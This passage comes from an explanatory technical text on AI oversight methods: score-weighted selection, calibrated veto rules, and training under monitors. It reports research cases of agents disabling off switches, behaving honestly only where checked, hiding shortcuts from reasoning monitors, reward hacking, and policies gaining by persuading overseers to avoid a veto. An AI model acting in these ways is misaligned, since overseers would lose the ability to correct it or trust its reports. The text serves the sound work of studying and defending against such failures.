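Like the product rule, this grows exponentially with x. When Khalaf and colleagues matched the two methods to the same average percentile, their KL divergences from the policy differed by at most 0.007 nats. For ordinary best-of-n, the difference is at most about 0.02 nats. The more useful advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that its strength can vary smoothly. With μ = 0.5, it draws 1.5 outputs on average, while best-of-n has no setting between one output and two. No output becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as it was under the policy.

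### Votes weighted by score

When a task has a short final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, several candidates may give the same one. The system can then take a weighted vote, adding up exp(w × score) over the candidates that give each answer, and return the answer with the largest total. The policy produces likely outputs more often, so each total estimates the probability the product rule gives to that answer across all the ways of reaching it.

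Suppose six of ten solutions to a problem give the answer 12 and score 0.5 each, three give 15 and score 0.7 each, and one gives 20 and scores 0.95. Best-of-n returns 20. Weighted voting returns 12 at weights below 3.47, 15 at weights between 3.47 and 4.39, and 20 at higher weights.

Voting protects against a single output that the overseer badly overrates, since that output has only one vote. It offers little protection when the policy makes the same mistake repeatedly, because each repetition adds a vote. It is also hard to use for code, because two correct patches rarely match word for word.

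### Limiting the pull of the highest scores

The product rule can concentrate probability on a few outputs with extreme scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the weight is 10, the top output becomes about 10 times as likely when scores are evenly spread, but up to 22,000 times as likely when high scores are very rare. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows that the number of samples needed to draw from the product rule by rejection sampling can therefore grow exponentially with the weight.

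The paper's alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, replaces the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This penalty depends on the square of how far each output's probability ratio, new to old, is from 1, so large increases are very expensive. The solution is:

new probability of a = p(a) × (s(a) − c)/β if s(a) is above the cut-off c, and 0 otherwise

β is the strength of the penalty, and c is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. In practice, the system draws a batch of outputs, estimates c from their scores, and then accepts each output with a probability proportional to (s(a) − c). It returns the first one it accepts.

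A standard inequality explains why the ratio is squared. The overseer's average error on the selected outputs is at most √(C·ε²), where ε² is its average squared error on the policy's ordinary outputs and C is the average probability ratio over the selected outputs. Penalizing the χ² divergence keeps C small, which limits the harm the overseer's errors can do. The system gains little from the scores if β is too large, and the overseer's errors dominate if β is too small. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds however many outputs the system draws. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, not exponentially.

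Sriraman and Block penalize only the part of an output's new probability that exceeds M times its old one. They set the penalty high enough to outweigh any gain in score from exceeding this limit. The best distribution then makes every output in the top 1/M by score exactly M times as likely as before and drops the rest. This is the quantilizer-like variant described earlier.

The build example shows how much these rules can differ when the policy samples:

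| Rule | How much likelier an output becomes | First policy's average | Second policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | No change | 0.15 | −2.25 |
| Product rule, best weight | Rises exponentially with its score | 1.41 | −1.23 |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.3 | Rises in a straight line above the cut-off | 3.00 | −0.36 |
| Random pick from the top half | Doubles if it is in the top half | 5.50 | 0.70 |

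The flattest rule does best because this overseer's worst mistake is giving its highest score, 0.95, to the faulty repair. If D were the correct repair and B the faulty one, the order of the rules would reverse. With the first policy, a random pick from the top half would then average −1.7, and the product rule with a weight of 10 would average 5.9.

### Comparisons with best-of-n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* also reports results for the pessimistic rule in the test of four reward models described earlier. Each table cell gives the change in accuracy relative to a single answer, first for the pessimistic rule and then for best-of-n.

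| Reward model | School mathematics | Mathematics and chemistry questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +1% / −6% | −1% / −6% | +3% / +3% |
| Gemma-RM | +6% / +4% | +14% / +8% | +18% / +15% |
| Llama-RM | +12% / +12% | +24% / +25% | +41% / +42% |
| ARMO-RM | +12% / +13% | +21% / +16% | +27% / +22% |

The pessimistic rule has the higher average in eight of the twelve cases, but only the first difference, with the weakest reward model on school mathematics, is clearly larger than the margins of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule because it used the best β for each case, while best-of-n used all 8,192 answers even where fewer would have worked better. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did at least as well, or needed fewer samples to do so.

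This is probably because each answer was either right or wrong. In that case, the theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to the best possible. Pessimism may help more where quality varies widely, but this experiment doesn't test that. The clearest practical benefit of pessimism is that it protects a developer who draws too many outputs.

Sriraman and Block report no experiments with their variant, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where extra draws do not have to be harmless. Their guarantee is also weaker when the output is compared with that of a different system, such as a stronger model. The possible loss from limited sampling is then about √(M/N) instead of 1/N. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, that is 0.1 instead of less than 0.001.

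### Adapting to each prompt

*Best-of-Tails*, Hsu and colleagues' method, chooses between the exponential and straight-line rules separately for each prompt. A setting α adjusts the rule smoothly from exponential (α = 1) to straight-line (α = 2). If one output scores 1 and another 0.5, with a penalty strength of 0.1, the exponential rule multiplies the odds of the first output by 148, compared with 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

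The system sets α based on how the highest scores for the prompt are distributed. If many outputs score close to the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail, it moves toward the cautious straight-line rule. If high scores are rare, it moves toward the exponential rule, because a cautious rule would seldom return one of the few excellent outputs. The estimate uses only about the top √N scores, so it is noisy with fewer than 50 outputs.

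In tests by Hsu and colleagues, soft best-of-n typically lost accuracy at large N, as best-of-n did. The pessimistic rule avoided this decline but soon stopped improving. Best-of-Tails also avoided it and reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule.

However, the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about errors. Best-of-Tails treats two prompts with identical scores the same way, even if the overseer's favourite is excellent for one and terrible for the other. Similarly, in the build example, exchanging the true values of B and D changes none of the probabilities or scores, but the first policy's best weight, which was between 1.04 and 4.60, rises above 4.60, so no method can find the right weight from the two rankings alone.

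### Finding the weight with true values

*HedgeTune*, a search algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds how strongly soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson or ordinary best-of-n should favor high scores, using a sample of outputs with both scores and true values. For soft best-of-n, it looks for the weight at which score and true value have zero covariance among the outputs the system would return. A larger weight helps if higher-scoring outputs still tend to be better, but the weight is already too large if they tend to be worse.

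A developer needs to collect these true values only once, for instance from careful human reviewers or from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use all the time. The weight can become wrong if the prompts, the policy or the overseer change.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the overseer's scores misleading for only the top few percent. Even when the top 5 percent had misleading scores, soft best-of-n with a tuned weight achieved about 10 percent more true value than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

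### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati's method, *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, adjusts the weight λ after every decision to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a target. The system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own score and the penalty Δ measures how far the overseers' scores for that action are from their scores for the fallback action.

The penalty adapts Attainable Utility Preservation, a method that discourages an agent from changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Because the penalty uses absolute differences, it is as large for an action that scores far above the fallback as for one that scores equally far below it. The overseers can disagree about what is good, as long as they score a risky action differently from the fallback.

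In the build example, this rule can use the policy's log-probability as U and asking the user (E) as the fallback. The penalties are then 0.65 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.10 for C, 0.15 for D and 0.25 for F. As λ rises, the first policy's choice changes from A to B at 1.04, to C at 5.11 and to E at 10.99. The second policy's changes from A to F at 1.18, to C at 3.41 and to E at 10.99. Neither policy picks the faulty repair at any λ, because it is no more likely than asking the user and its unusually high score now counts against it. Unlike a large weight in the product rule, which leads to the overseer's favourite, a large λ leads to the fallback.

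However, the rule also penalizes actions that the overseers rightly prefer to the fallback. If the overseer in the example had recognized the correct repair and scored it 1.00 instead of 0.60, the penalty would still have been 0.20.

After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad) and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the target loss rate and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and each good outcome lowers it by 0.015. One bad outcome raises λ as much as 19 good ones lower it, so λ stays level only if 5 percent of outcomes are bad. The system becomes less strict as good outcomes lower λ, so it tends to produce as many bad outcomes as the target allows.

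The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T decisions, the average loss is exactly α + (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT). Let λ̄ be the level above which the system always chooses the fallback. Once λ passes λ̄, losses stop and λ falls, so it can never exceed λ̄ by more than one step. Therefore:

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − initial λ)/η + 1)/T

In the build example, λ̄ is 10.99. If λ starts at zero and η is 0.3, the guarantee for a 5 percent target is 17.5 percent after 300 decisions and 5.4 percent after 10,000.

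The guarantee makes no assumption about which situations arise, and they can even be chosen to defeat the system. It does assume that:

- the numbers of possible situations and actions are finite;
- the fallback always has zero loss;
- at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the fallback;
- the system learns the true loss after each decision.

If every overseer gives a harmful action exactly the same score as the fallback, no value of λ can reliably block it. If the scores barely differ, λ has to be very large, which also blocks many good actions. Suppose a harmful action's utility is 0.9 higher than the fallback's. Blocking it takes a λ of 0.3 if the differences between the overseers' scores for the two actions add up to 3, but a λ of 9 if they add up to 0.1.

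### Results on software issues

In the main experiment, the agent wrote three patches for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite: one using a small number of steps, one a medium number and one a large number. The patch with the fewest steps, which never contained a deliberate security hole, was the fallback. The agent's score for a patch depended only on how many steps the agent had used to write it. A patch counted as solving the issue if it passed the project's tests, even if it contained a hole.

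| Method | Patches with a deliberate hole | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of bad patches close to each target, but the gain in solved issues was small. At the 5 percent target, it solved about seven more issues than the fallback alone and accepted 15 patches with security holes.

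The overseers' scores may have contributed little to this result. A system that used the most thorough patch in a random 9 percent of tasks, without using the scores, would also accept holes in 5 percent of tasks and would solve about 13.5 percent of the issues. Calibrated Collective Oversight solved 14.3 percent, which is two or three more issues. The experiment is good evidence that the update rule controls the error rate, but weak evidence that these overseers could tell good patches from bad ones.

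Further tests support this reading, and in each one λ adjusted to the signal it received. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and a 5 percent target, a single smaller overseer gave a rate of 7.1 percent, and ten gave 4.7 percent. With a 10 percent target, four ways of choosing the fallback gave rates between 9.8 and 11.1 percent.

In an earlier version of the experiment, a stricter target blocked more attempts to plant a hole but led the method to use the fallback more often. Five overseers each checked for a particular concern, such as dangerous code or unnecessary changes, and the fallback was to put off the decision. At a 5 percent target, the method blocked 79 percent of attempts and used the fallback in 66 percent of tasks. At a 20 percent target, it blocked 33 percent of attempts and used the fallback in 21 percent of tasks.

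### Results in text-based games

MACHIAVELLI is a set of text adventure games that records ethical violations such as deception, theft and betrayal. Overman and Bayati ran ten sessions of 100 steps in each of two games. The fallback was the action with the fewest violations. The loss counted only avoidable violations, so the agent was not penalized when every option was bad.

| Method | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
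|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

In the first game, the 15 percent target cut violations by about two fifths with no apparent loss of reward. In the second, it cut them by three fifths, but the reward fell by about a fifth. Oversight therefore lowers reward more in games that reward bad behaviour. A language model decided which actions were violations, so the results show control over violations as that model judges them, not necessarily as people would.

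### Compared with an adaptive voting threshold

Overman and Bayati also tested a voting method that works as a candidate filter. Each of ten overseers accepts a patch if its score is above a threshold. The system removes any patch that a majority rejects, then selects the one the agent ranks highest among the rest. After each task, it recalculates the threshold from all past results to bring the overall rate of bad patches to the target.

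The two methods performed about equally under stable conditions, although Calibrated Collective Oversight settled near its target two to seven times faster. The researchers then raised the chance of a secret instruction from 20 to 80 percent after 100 tasks and lowered it again after 200. The table gives the share of bad patches in each period.

| Target and method | Tasks 1–100 | Tasks 101–200 | Tasks 201–300 |
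|---|---|---|---|
| 5%: Calibrated Collective Oversight | 6.7% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| 5%: adaptive vote | 8.8% | 18.2% | 4.6% |
| 10%: Calibrated Collective Oversight | 12.0% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| 10%: adaptive vote | 12.5% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| 15%: Calibrated Collective Oversight | 14.4% | 15.1% | 14.4% |
| 15%: adaptive vote | 14.9% | 22.0% | 20.2% |

The voting method reacts slowly to sudden changes because its threshold depends on the whole history. This does not show that combining scores is better than filtering, because the two methods also differ in how they update. A voting threshold that moved a step after every outcome might have adapted just as well.

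Overman and Bayati isolated the benefit of adjusting λ in a simpler experiment, which compared their method with a fixed λ in a simulated landscape where the risk of harming wildlife rose and fell with the seasons. Both caused harm in about 22.5 percent of steps, but adjusting λ earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed λ, because it allowed bolder actions when the risk was low.

### When losses are late, noisy or invisible

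In the software experiment, the system learned immediately whether it had accepted a planted hole, because the researchers knew which patches contained one. A real company might discover a security hole months later, or never. If the system learns of losses up to D decisions late, the guarantee after T decisions weakens by D/T. For example, a delay of 1,000 decisions weakens it by ten percentage points after 10,000 decisions.

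Random errors in the observed losses average out over time, but consistent errors do not. If a fifth of the bad patches always go undetected, the system will hold the observed rate at 5 percent while the true rate is 6.25 percent. A policy that hides its failures well could therefore lower λ even while doing more harm.

Overman and Bayati also warn that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it becomes stricter only after something has gone wrong.

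### Re-ranking only when a gate opens

Both the product rule and Calibrated Collective Oversight score every candidate at every decision. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) re-rank a robot's actions only when an alarm flags the policy's choice for rechecking. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

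The paper starts with a joint score of the kind described above, the log-probability of a movement plus a weight times its predicted safety margin. Such a score can favour a movement that is safe in itself but leads to a dead end. The paper therefore derives an ideal score with a third factor, which in its simplest form is the probability that the same policy would finish the task safely after the movement.

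Suppose the policy gives one movement a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and the chances of then finishing safely are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the second movement scores higher. This form of the score needs no weight because the chance of finishing safely is already a probability.

A robot can't calculate that probability exactly while it is moving, so the practical method, VICS-G, uses a rough estimate. When the gate opens, VICS-G collects the policy's most likely movements and the one the policy had already sampled. It removes any that are much less likely than the top one or that look unsafe or unworkable, then scores the rest. A final check can still keep the original movement.

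Across six settings of Safety-CHORES, a benchmark for robot tasks, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by 1.9 to 57.5 percent. Success rates stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the policy's, and the average task length changed by less than one step. In one selected task, a robot had to find an apple. The policy alone failed with a safety cost of 23, and a method that considered only immediate safety stopped early with a safety cost of 3. VICS-G reached the apple with a safety cost of 11.

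The gate saves computation and leaves most of the policy's plan intact, which may matter because selecting at every step hurt the coding agents described earlier. But if the gate accepts a movement that leads to a dead end, the re-ranker never evaluates the alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues can limit the loss from a poor re-ranking under certain conditions, but not the loss from a dead end that the gate lets through.

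## When the policy learns from the overseer's decisions

A policy that trains on the overseer's decisions changes which actions it proposes, so an overseer that was accurate before training may not stay accurate.

In the build example, vetoing the deleted test (A) raises the first policy's average from 0.15 to 2.55 if the policy samples its actions. Suppose the developers now train this policy to avoid rejections. It might learn to repair the fault, or it might learn to keep the test but rename it so that the test program skips it. Renaming the test is just as harmful as deleting it, but suppose this overseer scores it at 0.60 and therefore allows it. If all of A's probability moves to renaming the test, rejections fall from 40 percent of decisions to none, but the average returns to 0.15, its value without the veto.

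### Selecting with a test or training against it

The same difference appears when developers use a test to judge whole models. Suppose 10 percent of the models they could train would be *aligned*, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developers use the test as a repeated veto, discarding each model that fails and training another by a different method until one passes, that model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

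Now suppose the developers change the training objective to penalize failing the test, and that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. Training will probably make that change, because it is much smaller than the change from misaligned to aligned. Nearly every model then passes, but still only about 10 percent are aligned. The test was 90 percent accurate on models that had not been trained on it, so that figure no longer applies.

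The case for discarding models depends on the methods failing independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that all the methods work and a 90 percent chance that none does. Developers who keep trying will eventually get a model that passes in either case, so the chance that it is aligned is only 10 percent. That chance depends heavily on how many models failed first. It is 50 percent if the first model passes, 10 percent after one failure, and about 1 percent after two.

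Discarding models that fail a test also achieves little when aligned models are very rare or the test is weak. If 1 percent of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Five independent tests like this would raise the chance to 24 percent. But if aligned models pass each test 80 percent of the time and misaligned ones 40 percent, developers would have to train about 75 models to find one that passes all five.

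Training on the test can sometimes be the better choice. By Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In the original example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and the ratio of pass rates is 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test may lower the ratio to 1, which makes the test uninformative, but it may also increase the share of models that are aligned to begin with. If that share rises from 10 to 60 percent, the developers do better than the 50 percent they would get by discarding failures. If it rises only to 30 percent, they do worse. Training on a test is more likely to help early on, when the model is not yet capable enough to pass by disguising its behaviour.

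### A model of overridden actions

Whether a policy learns to get around an override depends partly on its training algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this by extending the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The extension adds a function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the state and the agent's whole policy. Vetoes and candidate filters are special cases. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it also covers an overseer that examines how the policy would act in other states or inspects its internal workings.

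An agent can reduce the effect of an override in two ways. It can steer toward situations with less oversight, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. It can also change its policy so that the check lets its actions through. Langlois and Everitt worked out which of these each common learning objective encourages:

| What the algorithm learns | Example | Steers away from oversight? | Adapts to the check itself? |
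|---|---|---|---|
| Which policy earns the most reward overall | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| An action's value if the best possible actions follow | Q-learning | No | No |
| An action's value if the policy's own choices follow | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| An action's value if the actions really carried out follow | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and keep what earns the most reward, so they favour any variation that gets past the overseer. Q-learning instead estimates the value of each action in each state:

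value of an action = reward + γ × highest value of any action in the next state

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The formula uses the best next action whether or not the overseer would permit it. If the agent proposes a forbidden action and the overseer stops the task with a penalty of 3, Q-learning assigns the penalty to stopping. Its estimate for the forbidden action stays the same, so the agent keeps proposing it.

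Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the highest value with the value of one next action. In the virtual version, this is an action drawn from the policy, so the override again has no effect. In the empirical version, it is the action the system carried out. States where the overseer often intervenes then get low values, and the agent learns to avoid them. But once in such a state, it still chooses as if its action would go ahead.

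Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning ends up ignoring the override if the system keeps carrying out every action in every state. A veto that always blocks an action breaks this condition, so the agent never learns what the action would have earned. The result for empirical Sarsa is weaker because its equations sometimes have no solution.

### Simulated oversight and the off switch

To test these predictions, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which an agent chooses to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In both places, the reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit. In the simulation, doing the task as intended earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the corresponding rewards are 2 and 3. Stopping early carries a penalty of 3. Ten percent of the time, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose, so it gets some experience of both.

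If the agent is in reality, the overseer first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the overseer makes the agent stop. The average rewards in this table follow from these rules:

| Algorithm | Place chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
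| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

The behaviour each algorithm learned did not vary across the 100 training runs. Evolution strategies received the most reward by behaving well only where the overseer was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because the overseer keeps catching them misbehaving and so learns that the reward function is flawed.

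The off-switch environment is a small grid in which an overseer may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to leave it alone. Some virtual Sarsa runs switched between the two behaviours late in training, probably because training was unstable.

Ignoring overrides has a drawback. In another grid, the agent could earn a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored this change to their actions too. The other two algorithms avoided it. No algorithm behaved well in both grids, but a designer can choose what Q-learning ignores. If the training data contains the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of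 the environment and learns to avoid the drink.

These environments are tiny compared with a coding agent's. Developers usually train language models by raising the probability of outputs that earn a high reward, which is more like evolution strategies than Q-learning. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a language model will ignore an override during training.

A policy that has finished training can't adapt in this way. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between changes made before a policy is settled, to which it can adapt, and changes made afterwards. It compares a trained policy to a thermostat, which would not adjust if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. On this view, the system that adapts is the policy together with its training process.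 A veto added after training therefore doesn't change the policy's proposals, but it becomes a training signal if the developers later retrain the policy on the logged rejections.

Kenton and colleagues also show why replacing people with a model of them may not remove the problem. Suppose a system is trained to recommend articles that maximize clicks, as predicted by a model of its users. If the developers fitted this model to past clicks, it reflects how recommendations change people's opinions, and the system can learn to exploit that effect. A reward model fitted to reviewers' past verdicts could similarly reproduce whatever made those reviewers easy to persuade.

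### What to record when the overseer replaces an action

If the overseer replaces an action during training, the developers have to decide what the policy should learn from the result. Krasowski and colleagues describe four options. Suppose that in the build example the policy proposes deleting the test (A), the system asks the user instead (E), and the result is worth 1. With a penalty of 3 for triggering the safety check, the training data would contain:

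| Method | Training record |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | A earned 1 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | A earned −2 |
| Executed action | E earned 1 |
| Both | A earned −2, and E earned 1 |

Consider a policy that proposes deleting a test, and an overseer that has it ask the user instead. If only the proposed action is recorded, the policy learns that trying to delete the test is as good as asking the user. If only the executed action is recorded, the policy learns nothing about deleting the test. Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning records the executed action, which is why it ignores the overseer. If the proposed action is recorded instead, Q-learning treats the override as part of the environment and adapts to it.

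In the quadrotor benchmark described earlier, training with the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, averaged over five learning algorithms. This held whether the system replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones or with the closest safe ones. Policies trained with the penalty also earned more than the average for policies trained without any safety method. Recording the executed action, alone or with the penalty, seemed to help when the system chose the closest safe action but hurt when it chose a random one.

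Krasowski and colleagues think this is because some algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the training data came from the policy's own choices. Random replacements fit this assumption badly because they are often actions the policy would rarely have chosen. The researchers recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording executed actions only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's choices. They warn that in other environments the policy might avoid the penalty without behaving as intended.

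That was not possible in the benchmark, because the safety check never passed an unsafe action. When the overseer is imperfect, the policy has another way to avoid the penalty, which is to find harmful actions that the overseer does not recognize. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found in *Trial without Error* that a learned overseer could fail in this way when a policy was trained under it.

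A penalty also can't replace the veto entirely. In the video game Pong, Saunders and colleagues treated moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. An agent that received a large penalty for this but was not blocked never completely stopped. It was probably forgetting the penalty, because it had few new reminders once it had learned to avoid the area. Its probability of a catastrophic move kept changing, sometimes rising from almost zero to 0.3. The agent attempted no catastrophic moves when learning was switched off and it always took its top-ranked action.

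A policy that learns to behave well can also leave the overseer with too little training data. Saunders and colleagues trained the Pong overseer on the decisions of a person who watched the game. The person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the overseer needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. At first, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting the examples took about four hours. After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred in about one observation in 100,000, and collecting 120 would have taken 110 days. It is therefore better to collect an overseer's training data early, or from agents that deliberately look for ways to fail.

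### Penalties that reach written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it for signs of cheating. If training penalizes those signs, the model may learn to leave them out and keep cheating.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a Gemini model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of its shortcuts with no mention in the reasoning for an overseer to find rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The 61 percent fall therefore overstates any real improvement. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

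Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, to the reward function. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of training.

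The damage may not be inevitable. In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, the language models that graded the work could also see the reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. A grader that can see the reasoning does not necessarily lower the score because of it, whereas Google's penalty targeted the behaviour that the reasoning revealed. This could explain the different results, but the two companies' models and training also differed in other ways.

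### Training on the selected outputs

Developers can also train the policy to imitate the outputs the overseer selected, which is called *distillation*. A policy that learned perfectly from the winners of best-of-16 would match their quality with one draw instead of 16. If the original policy had a 1 percent chance of producing an output that the overseer always ranked first, the distilled policy would have about a 15 percent chance of producing it.

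Repeating the process has very different effects with a filter than with best-of-n. A policy that has learned perfectly from filtered outputs produces only outputs that the filter accepts, so a second round with the same filter changes nothing. In the build example with a threshold of 0.5, the first policy would average 3.58 after one round and stay there.

With best-of-n, every round adds optimization pressure. The best of two draws from a policy that already imitates best-of-2 is the same as the best of four draws from the original policy. After k rounds, the result is best-of-2ᵏ. For the first policy in the build example, this gives:

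| Rounds of best-of-2 distillation | Equivalent n | Average true value | Chance of the faulty repair (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.09 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.22 | 19% |
| 3 | 8 | −0.20 | 34% |
| 4 | 16 | −3.42 | 56% |
| 5 | 32 | −6.15 | 81% |

The limit on rare outputs also weakens over repeated rounds. One round of best-of-2 can at most double an output's probability, but ten rounds can make it up to 1,024 times as likely. A developer can prevent this by always drawing the candidates from the original policy. Collecting new human judgments of the trained policy's outputs between rounds can also help, because the overseer can learn from them to rate D lower.

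In real training, the policy may not fully learn the selected distribution, and it will also apply what it learns to new tasks. Its outputs may become less varied, which leaves an overseer less to choose from later. Cobbe and colleagues saw this loss of variety when they trained their mathematics policy for too long, but the coding agent in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* had greater coverage after training than before.

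A policy can also learn the behavior a filter was meant to remove from outputs that passed the filter. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers used a prompt that encouraged a model to game the tests in programming tasks, then discarded every answer that did so. They trained the model on the remaining answers, without that prompt. The trained model gamed the tests more often than it had before training.

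This probably happened because the model also learned from the reasoning that came with the answers. Half of the reasoning samples mentioned a test case, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. Of ten samples that one researcher picked out and read, two were clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven seemed innocent. Even a stricter overseer might have missed the problem if it judged each example separately, because the effect came from a slight tendency across the whole set.

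### When a policy gains by keeping the veto

A sufficiently capable policy might predict a veto without having trained under it. Researchers use the *off-switch game* to study whether such a policy would have a reason to avoid the veto. The policy can act immediately, do nothing, or propose the action to a person who can block it. In the simplest version, the policy's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are, and the person always judges the action correctly.

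Suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 6 on average, because the person allows it only when it is good. The policy therefore gains by keeping the veto. If the action were certain to be good, the veto would make no difference.

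When the person makes mistakes, the policy has to weigh the harm that the veto prevents against the good actions it blocks. Let p be the chance that the action is good, g its value if good, and b the harm it does if bad. Let r be the person's false rejection rate and m the false acceptance rate. If a rejected action is worth 0, keeping the veto is better than acting immediately when:

(1 − p) × (1 − m) × b > p × r × g

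For example, suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −20, and the person blocks 5 percent of good actions and allows 10 percent of bad ones. If the policy assigns a 90 percent probability to the action being good, it calculates an expected value of 7 for acting immediately and 8.35 for proposing the action first. At 99 percent, the values are 9.70 for acting and 9.39 for proposing. Acting immediately has the higher expected value above about 97 percent. An overconfident policy could therefore avoid a useful veto even though it has the same objective as the person.

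In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers a policy that treats both its goal and its ability to pursue that goal as settled. Such a policy expects no benefit from correction, so for almost any goal, a possible override lowers how much of the goal it expects to achieve. Clark argues that caring about human welfare only partly solves this. The policy would have a strong reason not to harm people, but it might still make a veto less likely by persuading the overseers or making itself indispensable.

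Such a policy might lose little by its own measure even if it harmed the overseers. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of a population of 10 million, and 100 of those people hold the veto. Losing all the welfare of those 100 people would lower the total by about 0.001 percent. Clark notes that people disagree about how common policies with settled goals are, and that a policy with an incentive to weaken the veto won't necessarily do so. The argument also does not apply to a policy that expects oversight to correct its mistakes, or to one with incomplete preferences, which does not rank every pair of outcomes. One prominent proposal for building AI that accepts being shut down relies on incomplete preferences.

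Training can also change whether a policy gains by keeping the veto. In the example with an imperfect person, the policy that is 90 percent sure gains 1.35 on average by proposing the action, and it estimates a 13.5 percent chance of rejection. If developers have trained it to treat every rejection as a penalty, a penalty of 10 cancels the gain, and a larger one gives the policy a reason to avoid review that would have helped the user.
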